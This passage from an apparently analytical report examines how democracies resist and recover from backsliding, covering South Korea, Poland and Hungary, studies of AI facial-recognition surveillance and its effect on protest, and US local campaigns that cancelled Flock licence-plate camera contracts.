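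This fits O'Donnell's point that exposure needs an institution with the power to act on it. But Laebens and Lührmann chose countries where erosion had stopped. Other countries may have lost their democracy despite the same combination of protest, scandal and court rulings, and we can't estimate how many from these three successes.

### Recoveries, and how long they last

Democracies that break down often recover. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a separate category, which V-Dem calls "U-turns", for cases where democratisation closely follows autocratisation and is linked to it. According to the V-Dem Institute, most countries that make a U-turn after a breakdown return to roughly their earlier level of democracy. But *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) argues that nearly all recoveries since 1994 have failed to last, partly because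 new governments are tempted to keep the powers their predecessors took. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses a stricter test of recovery, which requires a country to regain its original quality of democracy and keep it for at least five years.

| Source | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nord (2025) | 198 episodes of autocratisation, 1900–2023 | 102 (52%) became U-turns |
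| AlterNet's *Still 'at risk'*, on the debate over U-turns | 21 U-turns since 1994 | 19 declined again within five years |
| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries that backslid since 1990 | 4 recovered fully, only 1 for five years or more |

These figures are compatible because the first counts every turnaround, including autocracies that became harsher and then eased, while the others measure whether recent recoveries lasted. The older cases may be a poor guide to current ones. AlterNet reports that researchers on both sides agree that modern autocratisation differs from the older kind, because democracies before the 1990s tended to fall to coups or revolutions. An elected leader who spends years filling courts and agencies with supporters leaves more for a successor to undo.

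Protest and elections therefore have a reasonable record of removing leaders but a much weaker one of restoring what those leaders damaged. Three recent cases show in more detail who did what.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. The constitution allows a majority of the Assembly to end martial law, but to do so, 151 of its 300 members had to reach the chamber before soldiers cleared it.

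The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked people to come, and thousands did. They stood in front of military vehicles, argued with soldiers and helped members over the fence, while staff inside piled furniture against the doors. The army was also slow. The capital's defence command delayed permission for the special forces' helicopters to fly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out, which Yoon denied. No soldiers reached the chamber in time. Shortly after 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way before dawn.

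Only the Assembly could cast that vote. No court could have ruled that night, and party leaders had no force of their own. But the Assembly might not have had the chance to vote without the crowd. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The court's account can't prove that the crowd was decisive, since hesitant troops might have failed even on empty streets, but few cases offer better evidence that civilians changed the result.

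The protests also put pressure on Yoon's party. Most of its members boycotted a first impeachment vote on 7 December, which failed. After another week of large demonstrations, at least 12 party members voted with the opposition, and impeachment passed with four votes to spare.

### Poland, 2015 to 2023

Law and Justice, Poland's nationalist conservative party, won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015. Within about a year it had taken control of the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, despite large marches in the tribunal's defence.

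In October 2016 Poland's parliament was considering a bill from a conservative campaign group, Ordo Iuris, to ban almost all abortions. Women stayed away from work and marched in cities across the country, and parliament rejected the bill three days later. In October 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal, which the government now controlled through the ruling party's appointees, imposed a near-total ban, giving the government what it had failed to get from parliament. Much larger protests followed, but the government only delayed publishing the ruling, and it took effect in January 2021.

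Crowds gathered outside Polish courthouses in July 2017 to protest three bills that would put judges under political control. President Andrzej Duda unexpectedly vetoed two of the bills, but he signed revised versions in December.

In Poland, judges' associations and volunteer lawyers documented disciplinary cases against judges and helped bring the dispute before European courts, work that the country's captured institutions would not do. The European Commission then withheld billions of euros, leverage that no Polish campaign group had. Before the October 2023 election, campaign groups urged women and young people to vote. Turnout reached 74%, the highest since the end of communism. Among people under 30 it was about 69%, according to exit polls, up from 46% four years earlier. Three opposition groups together won 248 of the 460 seats.

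No one can say how many of those votes the campaigns produced. Inflation, anger over abortion and a bitter contest between the parties would have raised turnout without them. Law and Justice still won the most votes, 35%, but lost power because its opponents were willing to govern together. Its allies in the presidency, first Duda and then Karol Nawrocki, have since blocked much of the repair work. Somer and McCoy count Poland among their four recoveries, but three years is too short to meet their test.

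### Hungary, 2026

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used them to rewrite the constitution and the election law. Its allies came to control most of the news media. Boese and colleagues list Hungary among the democracies that broke down. In 2022 six opposition parties ran together, with help from many civic groups, but Fidesz won another two-thirds majority.

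Hungary voted again on 12 April 2026. Tisza, a party almost unknown two years earlier, won more than two thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded that evening after 16 years in power.

Tisza's rise began with journalism. In February 2024 the independent news site 444 reported that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. She resigned eight days later. The next day Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider and the ex-husband of the justice minister who had countersigned the pardon, attacked the government in an interview on Partizán, a YouTube channel that relies on donations. He soon took over Tisza, toured the country for two years and built a network of local volunteer groups. In 2025 the government drafted a law that could have cut off money to campaign groups and outlets with foreign funding, then postponed it after protests.

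A few reporters exposed the pardon. The courts and the state broadcaster would not have done so, and the existing opposition parties had failed to make much of earlier scandals. But Hungary also had good investigative journalists in 2022, when Orbán won easily. By 2026 it also had a defector whom former Fidesz voters trusted, a stagnant economy after very high inflation, and a single strong challenger. Orbán's own election law, which gives the largest party extra seats, then worked against him. Comparing two elections in the same country doesn't rule out every other explanation, but it suggests that independent journalism was not sufficient.

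### Why strong civil societies may look stronger than they are

Countries with many active groups tend also to be richer, with older parties and more independent courts, and any of these might be what protects them. Suppose that 40 threatened democracies have independent courts and 40 don't. Half of those with independent courts survive, and a tenth of the others do, whatever civil society does. If 30 of the first 40 have a strong civil society but only 10 of the second 40, the survivors look like this:

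| | Strong civil society | Weak civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Independent courts | 15 of 30 | 5 of 10 |
| Captured courts | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 |
| All countries | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Civil society does nothing in this example, and yet it appears to double the chance of survival.

One remedy is to compare countries whose courts are equally strong, but this hides some of what civil society achieved if lawyers and protesters help keep the courts independent. Dworschak raises the same problem about crowd size, which Chenoweth and Stephan treat both as a factor to control for and as the main way that nonviolence works. When he left crowd size out, the advantage of nonviolence grew and was less sensitive to failed campaigns missing from the data, but unmeasured differences between campaigns could still have explained it. People also protest most when a government has become most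 threatening, so mobilisation can coincide with bad outcomes even where it helps.

Comparisons between similar countries are more informative. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) matches similar democracies that were in decline, such as South Korea and Slovenia with Hungary. Matching removes some differences in wealth and history but not differences that nobody has measured, and few countries match closely.

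### When civil society helps the other side

In a 1997 article, the political scientist Sheri Berman argued that civil society helped undermine democracy in Weimar Germany, contrary to the assumption so far that it defends democracy. Germans in the 1920s joined clubs, leagues and professional associations in huge numbers because the political parties, especially those of the middle class, seemed remote and ineffective. These groups rarely brought together people of different classes or religions. The Nazis recruited experienced organisers from them and used their networks to reach whole communities. Berman thought the Nazis could not have won over so many Germans so quickly if civil society had been weaker.

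Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth later tested this with records of clubs in 229 German towns and cities. People joined the Nazi Party faster where there were more clubs per head, even when the clubs were choirs or animal breeders' societies. The link was weaker in Prussia, which had a stable democratic government for most of the 1920s. That supports Berman's view that associations strengthen whatever political system they operate in.

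Her argument applies less to groups that exist to watch the government. An extremist party can reach a roomful of neighbours through a choir, but it gains very little from a legal charity that sues over surveillance. Skills and networks are still available to anyone, though, and Ordo Iuris used a petition as competently as its opponents used marches. The number of organisations in a country is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe. Their aims matter more, as does whether parties and courts are strong enough to turn their demands into law.

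### Where cheap work fits in

None of these datasets counts records requests, legal filings or news reports. Chenoweth's list covers mass campaigns and V-Dem rates whole countries, so neither can measure what small actions contributed. Researchers have instead tested a few of those actions in field experiments. The 51% success rate comes from movements in which people risked prison or death, so it isn't a good estimate for low-risk actions such as attending a meeting at city hall.

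In the three cases, the actions that took little effort or risk mostly came early and needed something bigger to follow. One news report brought down Hungary's president, but it took a new party and two more years to remove the government. European money gave Polish lawyers' filings much of their force. South Korea's rescue took a single night, but it was risky because the people in front of the vehicles were facing armed soldiers.

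Chenoweth also finds that movements which plan, train and build coalitions before they protest tend to attract larger and more varied crowds. This may be the best argument in the historical record for such preparation, which is mostly inexpensive. But the same research shows that movements began to lose more often as they came to rely on the tactic that was easiest to arrange, which is a reason to be wary of choosing tactics for their convenience.

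Strikes are harder to organise but can win faster. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China and keep out the coronavirus. The hospitals could not run without the strikers, and the government soon shut all but three of the checkpoints. That June, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and two years later the union behind the strike disbanded.

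## Does AI surveillance already weaken protest?

A government that can follow its critics' movements and messages can frighten people into staying at home, or arrest the organisers before anyone marches. It can also identify marchers afterwards and punish them one at a time. It may need fewer police officers to do all this. Most of the evidence comes from China, where the police have bought facial recognition on a huge scale and the finance ministry keeps a database of the contracts.

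### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, ran the most careful test so far. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from companies that make facial recognition. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It listed 9,267 local events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as for a policy change, and threats, such as of a boycott.

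Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more events of unrest in a quarter, or one standard deviation more, its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter. They had bought only slightly more just before the unrest, which suggests that they were reacting to it.

A booming city might have both more unrest and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues looked for unrest that happened partly by chance. Suppose people in two cities are ready to protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but a thunderstorm keeps people home in one city. The storm has nothing to do with the police budget, so if the two police forces later buy different amounts of software, the difference in unrest is probably the reason. Beraja and colleagues used an algorithm to find which combinations of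 18 weather measurements and same-day unrest elsewhere best predicted local unrest. When they used only this predicted unrest, its effect on purchases was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 in the simple estimate. The 0.38 is probably too high, because the algorithm splits the data at random and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

They then tested whether the software reduced unrest. Comparing places that had a lot of it with places that had little would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. They asked instead whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. Leaving out the adjustments for place and date, they estimated that

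unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI − 0.01 × AI

When the weather predicts one standard deviation more unrest, unrest rises by 0.92 standard deviations in places where the police had accumulated an average number of facial recognition contracts by the previous quarter. Where the number of contracts was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone had no such effect.

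### How reliable is that result?

The 95% range for the reduction is wide, from almost nothing to about half. The last term in the equation is close to zero, so the software made hardly any difference in average weather. It seems to have made surges of unrest smaller without lowering the usual level.

Unlike the weather, police purchases don't vary by chance. A force that buys a lot of software may also recruit more informers or train its officers better, and either could explain a fall in unrest. Beraja and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, and allowing for police hiring hardly changed the result. These checks make it more believable that the software itself reduces unrest, but they can't rule out a reform that brought in software and informers together. GDELT also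 relies on news reports, so if police break up a gathering before any reporter hears of it, the count falls even though people turned up.

Judging by the results of Beraja and colleagues, facial recognition probably helps Chinese police contain local unrest. The researchers don't claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

### Do people stay at home, or do the police arrest organisers first?

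Beraja and colleagues counted events rather than people, and their data can't separate the effect of public fear from that of efficient policing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) goes beyond these data when it summarises the research as showing that fewer people protest once the police have the software, and suggests that the software's mere existence suppresses unrest.

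*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, tries to separate the two. It uses computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more cameras don't have fewer protests, which is evidence against the idea that fear of being watched keeps people at home. Cameras reduce protest only within about 200 metres, and some of that protest seems to move just outside this range. Cities whose authorities have bought facial recognition do have fewer protests, especially where there are also many cameras. The paper suggests that this is because the software lets police find organisers before a protest grows. The facial-recognition result is only a correlation, though, and it has the same problem with purchases as *AI-tocracy*.

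*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) has more direct evidence of arrests. In Xu's theory, dictators don't know which citizens are determined opponents, because people hide their views for fear of punishment. Dictators therefore have to keep everyone else content with schools, hospitals and welfare, so that the determined opponents find few allies. Surveillance lets dictators identify and arrest these opponents instead, which is cheaper.

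Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared arrests in these counties with arrests elsewhere, before and after the cameras arrived. Police in the pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13. That nearly doubles the rate, but it is only about 66 more people a year across all 660 counties. Most of the prisoners in his data had been involved in speech, association or spreading information, all of which people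 need to organise a protest.

By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data. Much of this system also predates modern AI, and a list of names and a scanner at a ticket office were enough to stop a petitioner.

Early arrests are therefore a better-supported explanation than general fear, at least for why there are fewer protests in China. Fear may still affect what people say. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* describes a test of self-censorship in Kazakhstan, but people who censor themselves online may still join a march.

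### Punishment afterwards

A protester in a large crowd used to be fairly safe, because the police could arrest only those they caught or already knew. Recorded video and facial recognition reduce that protection. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), published by the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, argues that governments identify people after a protest to make being seen there personally riskier.

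In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin protested alone and peacefully by riding the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on social media, probably used facial recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation.

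Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition against people who had joined anti-government protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The government was also considering linking the system to its tax and immigration agencies. Many local organisations called for a ban, with little or no effect.

Syria's civil war provides better measurements of how governments choose their victims. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) argues that cutting off the internet makes organising harder but also deprives the security services of messages they use to work out whom to look for. She used software to classify more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government as either targeted at particular people or indiscriminate. In her early results (Gohdes 2014), about one in four killings was targeted in regions with full internet access, compared with fewer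 than one in ten in regions with none.

The government may have cut the internet in towns it already planned to shell, so the shutdowns didn't necessarily cause the indiscriminate killing. The figures also cover wartime violence, and don't show whether targeted killing reduced protest. The trade-off still matters for AI, because a government with face-recognition cameras could shut down the internet and still know who was at a protest.

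### Does surveillance need fewer officers?

Beraja and colleagues found that local police hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the clearest sign so far of AI replacing people who might refuse an order, but it covers only new recruits.

Xu's figures suggest the opposite. Counties with the first stage of Golden Shield spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have. The savings came from welfare and other public services, where spending grew more slowly, by an amount about 60% larger than the extra security spending. If Xu is right, surveillance can hurt people who have never considered protesting, because the government has less need to keep them happy.

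China also employs many people to watch their neighbours. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes local agents who visit people the authorities consider a threat, record who moves in and out, and try to settle complaints before they turn into collective action. Agents who fail lose points and pay. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), this organisation, combined with technology, makes China's system formidable, and other governments can't get the same results by buying the hardware.

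So no government has yet shown that it can control a country without willing staff. But protesters may find those staff harder to win over. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital control gives protesters fewer chances to persuade a government's supporters to defect. Crowds in Seoul could argue with the soldiers in front of them, but they would never have met an analyst who watched them on a screen.

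### Does AI favour autocrats?

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue that AI doesn't always help autocracies. The China Dissent Monitor has recorded more protests in China as surveillance has grown. Many are about unpaid wages, seized land or pollution, which surveillance doesn't resolve. Carrozza and colleagues add that surveillance may erode trust in the government, and that people with less trust are more likely to protest.

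That is good evidence against total control, but it doesn't show that surveillance fails. Suppose an economic slump would have raised the number of protests by 40%, and surveillance prevents a quarter of them. The total still rises by 5%, since 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05. The Dissent Monitor began only in 2022, after facial recognition had spread, so it can't provide a baseline from before then. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some protests.

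They are more worried about countries that are still becoming autocratic, where they think AI helps rulers more than it hinders them. China spent decades building its network of local committees and informers. A government without such a network can now buy cameras, software and training as a package. Beraja and colleagues found that winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest tripled a Chinese company's chances of starting to export. Later research on the trade, summarised in Taipei Times (2024), found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest, but found no such pattern for American facial recognition.

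The Diplomat's warning about hardware suggests that the package is less useful than PRIO fears, but both agree that buyers get a real improvement. An unstable government may need only to find a few dozen organisers, which may not require a system as good as China's.

### Uprisings under surveillance

Several recent protest movements have faced governments with strong surveillance, and their results varied widely.

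| Protests | Surveillance | Immediate result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, 2020 | Software that searched camera footage for faces | President Lukashenko stayed in power | Police arrested tens of thousands of people |
| China, November 2022 | Facial recognition, phone tracking and censorship | The government dropped most of its zero-COVID rules within weeks | Police traced participants and held some for months |
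| Kenya, June 2024 | City cameras and suspected phone tracking | President Ruto withdrew a tax bill | Dozens of government critics were victims of abductions |
| Bangladesh, July–August 2024 | Interception of calls and messages, then an internet shutdown | Prime Minister Hasina fled the country | An interim government took over |
| Hungary, June 2025 | A law allowing facial recognition to identify people at a banned Pride march | At least 100,000 people marched, by most estimates | Police took no action against marchers, but prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor |

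Surveillance didn't decide these outcomes by itself. In Bangladesh, security forces killed hundreds of people, but the army would not keep shooting to save Hasina. In Belarus, the security forces stayed loyal and Russia backed Lukashenko. China's protesters won a change that the spread of the virus and a weak economy were already making hard to avoid. Some protesters also called for the country's leader to step down, but he stayed in power.

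Hungary's case is the most encouraging for civil society, even though CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, called the law a disturbing example of facial recognition restricting the right to protest. The threat of a fine is a weak deterrent when a hundred thousand people ignore it together, and the city had helped by declaring the march a municipal event. Participants in smaller marches would have had less protection.

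Like Chenoweth's list of campaigns, this table probably leaves out failed protests. When police arrest organisers early enough, no crowd gathers, so judging by famous protests makes surveillance look less effective than it is.

### Would the results carry over to democracies?

Facial recognition works as well in a democracy as in China, but police in a democracy can do less with the names it gives them. They usually need evidence of a crime, and a lawyer can challenge them. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a working paper on Huawei's projects in Africa, adds that elected governments face transparency laws, independent media and a greater risk of prosecution for officials who break the law. These constraints do most to prevent the early arrest of organisers, which is probably the main effect of AI surveillance in China. The reduction of a quarter reported in *AI-tocracy* therefore shouldn't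 be applied to democracies, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for one.

Existing research in democracies is mostly about experiences and attitudes. *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?* (Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) introduces a study of how Dutch police and activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion experience surveillance. Such a study can show how activists adapt, but not how many people stay away. In late 2022, David Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about a hypothetical government system that combined facial recognition with other data. About 41% of those who learned that it could identify people at unauthorised protests approved, according to *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. Approval was 33% among people under 30 and 51% among those over 60. Americans'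 approval was the lowest among the five countries surveyed, but still a lot of support for a system that could track protesters.

The same article describes how US immigration agents now scan faces in the street with an app and use software that can track phones from a protest to their owners' homes. The location data comes from advertising companies, and because the agency can buy it, agents don't need the warrant they would need to get it from a phone company. This weakens the protection that legal limits on surveillance give protesters.

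Some protesters are also less protected than others. A citizen who appears on a list of marchers may face no penalty, while a foreign student might lose a visa without being charged with a crime. The unions suing over social media surveillance say some of their members have stopped posting. Fear of this kind could keep people away from protests even if the police never arrest anyone.

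## What have campaigns against government use of AI won?

Police can also track people by their cars. The company Flock Safety supplies roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle. Its software reads the licence plate and records the make, model and colour, so an officer can search for a car without knowing its plate number. Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce* reports that the company said in August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and that they scanned plates more than 20 billion times a month.

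Police have used license plate readers for years, but Flock joined them into a national network. A detective tracing a car across several states once had to call other departments, any of which could ask why. An officer on Flock's network can search cameras in thousands of towns without speaking to anyone there. TechSpot (2026) mentions reports that a Texas sheriff's office used the network to look for a woman who had had an abortion, and that federal agents used the cameras to identify people at a gun show.

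### Who organised the campaign, and what it cost

Several groups, activists and politicians have campaigned against Flock, with no single organisation in charge. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes Will Freeman, a Colorado activist whose website, DeFlock, had mapped more than 76,000 plate readers by February 2026 with the public's help. Secure Justice, an Oakland group, lists governments that leave Flock in its *Flock Termination Tracker*. ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026) gives residents contract wording to propose to their city. The Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm better known for defending property rights, collects cases of police misuse. Politicians in both parties have joined in, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

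A few residents with time to spare did much of the local work. In Pflugerville, Texas, Sam Aly filed a public records request. The reply showed that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's cameras for months. The city manager had staff cover the lenses, and the council then voted unanimously to end the contract (Petrovich, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, 2026). Near Kansas City, a lawyer named Robin Martinez began sending requests to his local government after he saw a Flock camera on a pole in his neighbourhood (KCUR, *More than 2 dozen Kansas City-area cities bought Flock cameras. Here's where*, 2026).

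A records request and an evening of public comment are low-cost in the sense used here. The campaign in Fresno, California, took more effort, as residents kept it going for almost a year. Some opponents also broke the law, and there have been hundreds of reports of people vandalising the cameras or cutting them down.

### How a council changes its mind

The city council in Flagstaff, Arizona, ended its contract with Flock after the police had tried to compromise. The police took the city's 36 cameras off Flock's national and state networks, shared data with only two local agencies, and kept it for 14 days instead of 30. At a council meeting in December 2025, a deputy chief defended the cameras as valuable, and residents then dominated the public comments. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped to keep the cameras with tighter rules, but she told NPR that she came to see the community had lost trust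 in Flock.

In many other cities, the turning point was a discovery that embarrassed officials. California forbids its cities to share license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Santa Cruz learned that Flock had put the city's data on the national network anyway, and the council voted to leave on 13 January 2026, six days after an immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. In Mountain View, the police chief had designed the city's trial to keep federal agencies out, but an audit showed that they had gained access. The city switched off all 30 cameras within days, and its council voted unanimously to leave, according to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*.

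These officials had approved the cameras themselves, and it is much easier for a councillor to say that a supplier broke its word than to admit that the critics were right about surveillance. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, also made it easier to blame the company when he wrote to customers that activists were mounting a "coordinated attack" on them. The police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied that the local critics were practising democracy, and days later the city announced that it would stop using Flock.

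Campaigners can't take credit for every cancellation, though. The Institute for Justice (2026) gives a short reason for most of the contracts in its database. It mentions objections from residents or the public in only about a third of its 30 entries for October 2026. In others it lists cost, misuse elsewhere or an internal review. In September, Plano, Texas, switched its cameras off after the state's governor stopped funding the technology, and two Florida cities cancelled because the state had banned the cameras from its roadsides. Some of these officials may have been reacting to the national campaign without saying so, but a shortage of money would have ended some contracts anyway.

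### How many contracts ended?

Published totals of canceled Flock camera contracts range from 23 to about 300. Common Dreams (2026) uses a count by Ban Flock Cameras, a public information project. The lowest total comes from the Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026), but the article's text refers to about 23 city councils, not 23 states.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
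|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras, in Common Dreams | August 2021 to May 2026 | Flock contracts ended | 82, of which 39 in 2026 |
| Washington Examiner | From January 2026 | City council votes to cancel, reject, not renew or switch off | About 23 |
| Secure Justice, in TechSpot | 2021 to late August 2026 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock | 214, of which 165 in 2026 |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | Contracts cancelled with any supplier, without pauses or switches | 284 |
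| Secure Justice, in Engadget | 2026, up to early December | Governments that cancelled or didn't renew with Flock | About 300 |

Most of the gap comes from timing. Ban Flock Cameras and Secure Justice have similar counts for the years before 2026, with 43 and 49 endings respectively. The pace then rose, and Secure Justice recorded 90 in August 2026 alone. The *Washington Examiner* also counted only council votes, which leaves out the many places where a mayor, sheriff or police chief decided.

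The two counts also use different definitions. Secure Justice includes suspensions and cities that left Flock for a competitor, while the Institute for Justice excludes both. The Institute's count of 284 is therefore the best measure of how many places gave up a set of plate readers, although it lists Newburgh, New York, twice.

Even 300 is only about 5% of the 6,000 communities that Flock claims. The Kansas City figures are a better guide because reporters there asked every city with more than 1,000 people for its contracts. At least 30 of the 77 cities had bought Flock cameras, and four of those had suspended or ended the arrangement.

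Flock said in August that new city partnerships were outpacing non-renewals by about ten to one, without saying how many new partners it had. If it had counted all 165 of that year's departures, it would have needed about 1,650 new cities in under eight months. But "non-renewals" may mean only contracts that expired, not those that cities ended early. The Institute for Justice classified 21 of the 30 cases from October as early terminations, so Flock's ratio could be accurate and still leave out most departures.

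In December Flock announced that it was cutting 391 of its 1,409 jobs. Its founders called the past year the hardest they had faced, and the company blamed slower-than-expected growth, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming At Crossroads Over Flock Cameras* (2026). Flock was still growing, so its network may have gained more cities than it lost. But the campaign clearly hurt the company, which is more than most campaigns against a supplier achieve.

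### The police case for the cameras

Police mainly value plate readers for finding stolen cars and suspects who drive away. Denver police told CBS News that the readers had helped them recover over 400 stolen vehicles and had also helped in shooting and homicide cases. In Santa Ana, California, the cameras helped in 55 cases in six months, including 18 vehicle thefts and six firearm crimes, according to a city memo reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). Plate readers also helped police find the body of the man suspected of the December 2025 shooting at Brown University.

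Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, renewed its contract unanimously in April 2026 despite residents' objections. Mayor Lynn Deutsch said that shoplifting had led to store closures and the loss of hundreds of jobs in the city. She had asked for tighter terms before the renewal, and she believes the cameras reduced crime. Supporters also argue that misuse is rare. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026), officials say that an audit of 115,578 searches by Atlanta police flagged about 79 for further review.

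The cameras' benefits are real but hard to measure. Counting the cases in which cameras helped doesn't show how many the police would have solved anyway, and a fall in one suburb's crime rate could have other causes. Results also vary by place. FOX 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety* reports that the police in Taylor, Texas, concluded that their eight cameras had been much less useful than expected. Audits may also miss an officer who types a plausible false reason for a search.

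For a councillor, though, the two risks are unequal. If a city removes its cameras and a killer escapes, voters will know whom to blame. Mike Karbassi, a councilman in Fresno, said he didn't want such an escape on his conscience. But it is hard to identify anyone who avoided being tracked because the cameras were removed.

### Cancelling a contract doesn't switch off the camera

Flock owns its cameras and is supposed to collect them when a contract ends. The council in Plymouth, Minnesota, voted to end its contract in September 2026. The police chief waited more than a week for Flock to respond, then had his staff unplug the cameras. Nearby Dayton discovered, after taking its cameras down, that at least one was back in service without the city's permission, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (2026). Work crews in Henrico County, Virginia, removed more than 120 cameras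 themselves, according to TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county*.

Private cameras are a more lasting problem. Homeowners' associations and shops also rent cameras from Flock, and a city's decision doesn't bind them. Los Angeles let its police agreement with Flock lapse in 2026, but scores of the company's cameras still operate in the city. Police say they can't use these cameras without a new city agreement, which could restore their access.

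### What replaced Flock

Denver had one of the longest fights. In May 2025 its council voted 12–0 against extending the Flock contract, after which the mayor said he would continue the trial anyway, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025). The city later discovered that it had been sharing data with 81 agencies in Colorado and more than 6,000 elsewhere. In February 2026 the mayor gave up on Flock and proposed to hire Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. ACLU of Colorado's *Denver City Council Approves New Axon Contract to Replace Flock* records the result on 31 March, a 7–6 vote with the council president breaking a tie. (Researchers could learn a lot by comparing cities on either side of votes this close.)

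Denver replaced 110 Flock cameras with 50 from Axon on a one-year contract, kept ownership of the data and limited storage to 21 days. About a dozen investigators had access to the new system at first, and they used it in 24 cases between July and early November. Denver7's *Denver weighs stricter rules on surveillance technology* (2026) reports that the police opened it to trained officers across the department on 5 November. Denver's campaigners therefore won fewer cameras and an end to automatic national sharing, but no law yet secured either change, as the council was still working on an ordinance to restrict the system's use.

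Other cities followed the same route, often with less to show for it:

| City | Immediate win | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Police let the Flock agreement lapse | Axon trial with hundreds of readers on streetlights |
| Reno, Nevada | City ended its Flock contract | Up to 50 fixed Axon readers, with live video, under an eight-year deal |
| Fresno, California | Flock contract expires in February 2027 | 88 Axon readers in a five-year, $26.6 million deal |
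| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | City won't renew with Flock | Axon readers, in the same number and mostly the same places |

Reno's council approved the contract by five votes to two (Heath, 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*), and the public had only six days to read the terms (KUNR, 2026, *‘We got this incredibly wrong’*). Fresno's council approved Axon's plate readers unanimously, on the condition that it vote on an ordinance governing them before anyone turns them on (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). Police in Cedar Rapids told a sceptical audience that Axon keeps no central store of plate data (Iowa Public Radio, 2026, *Cedar Rapids trades Flock cameras for Axon automated license plate readers*).

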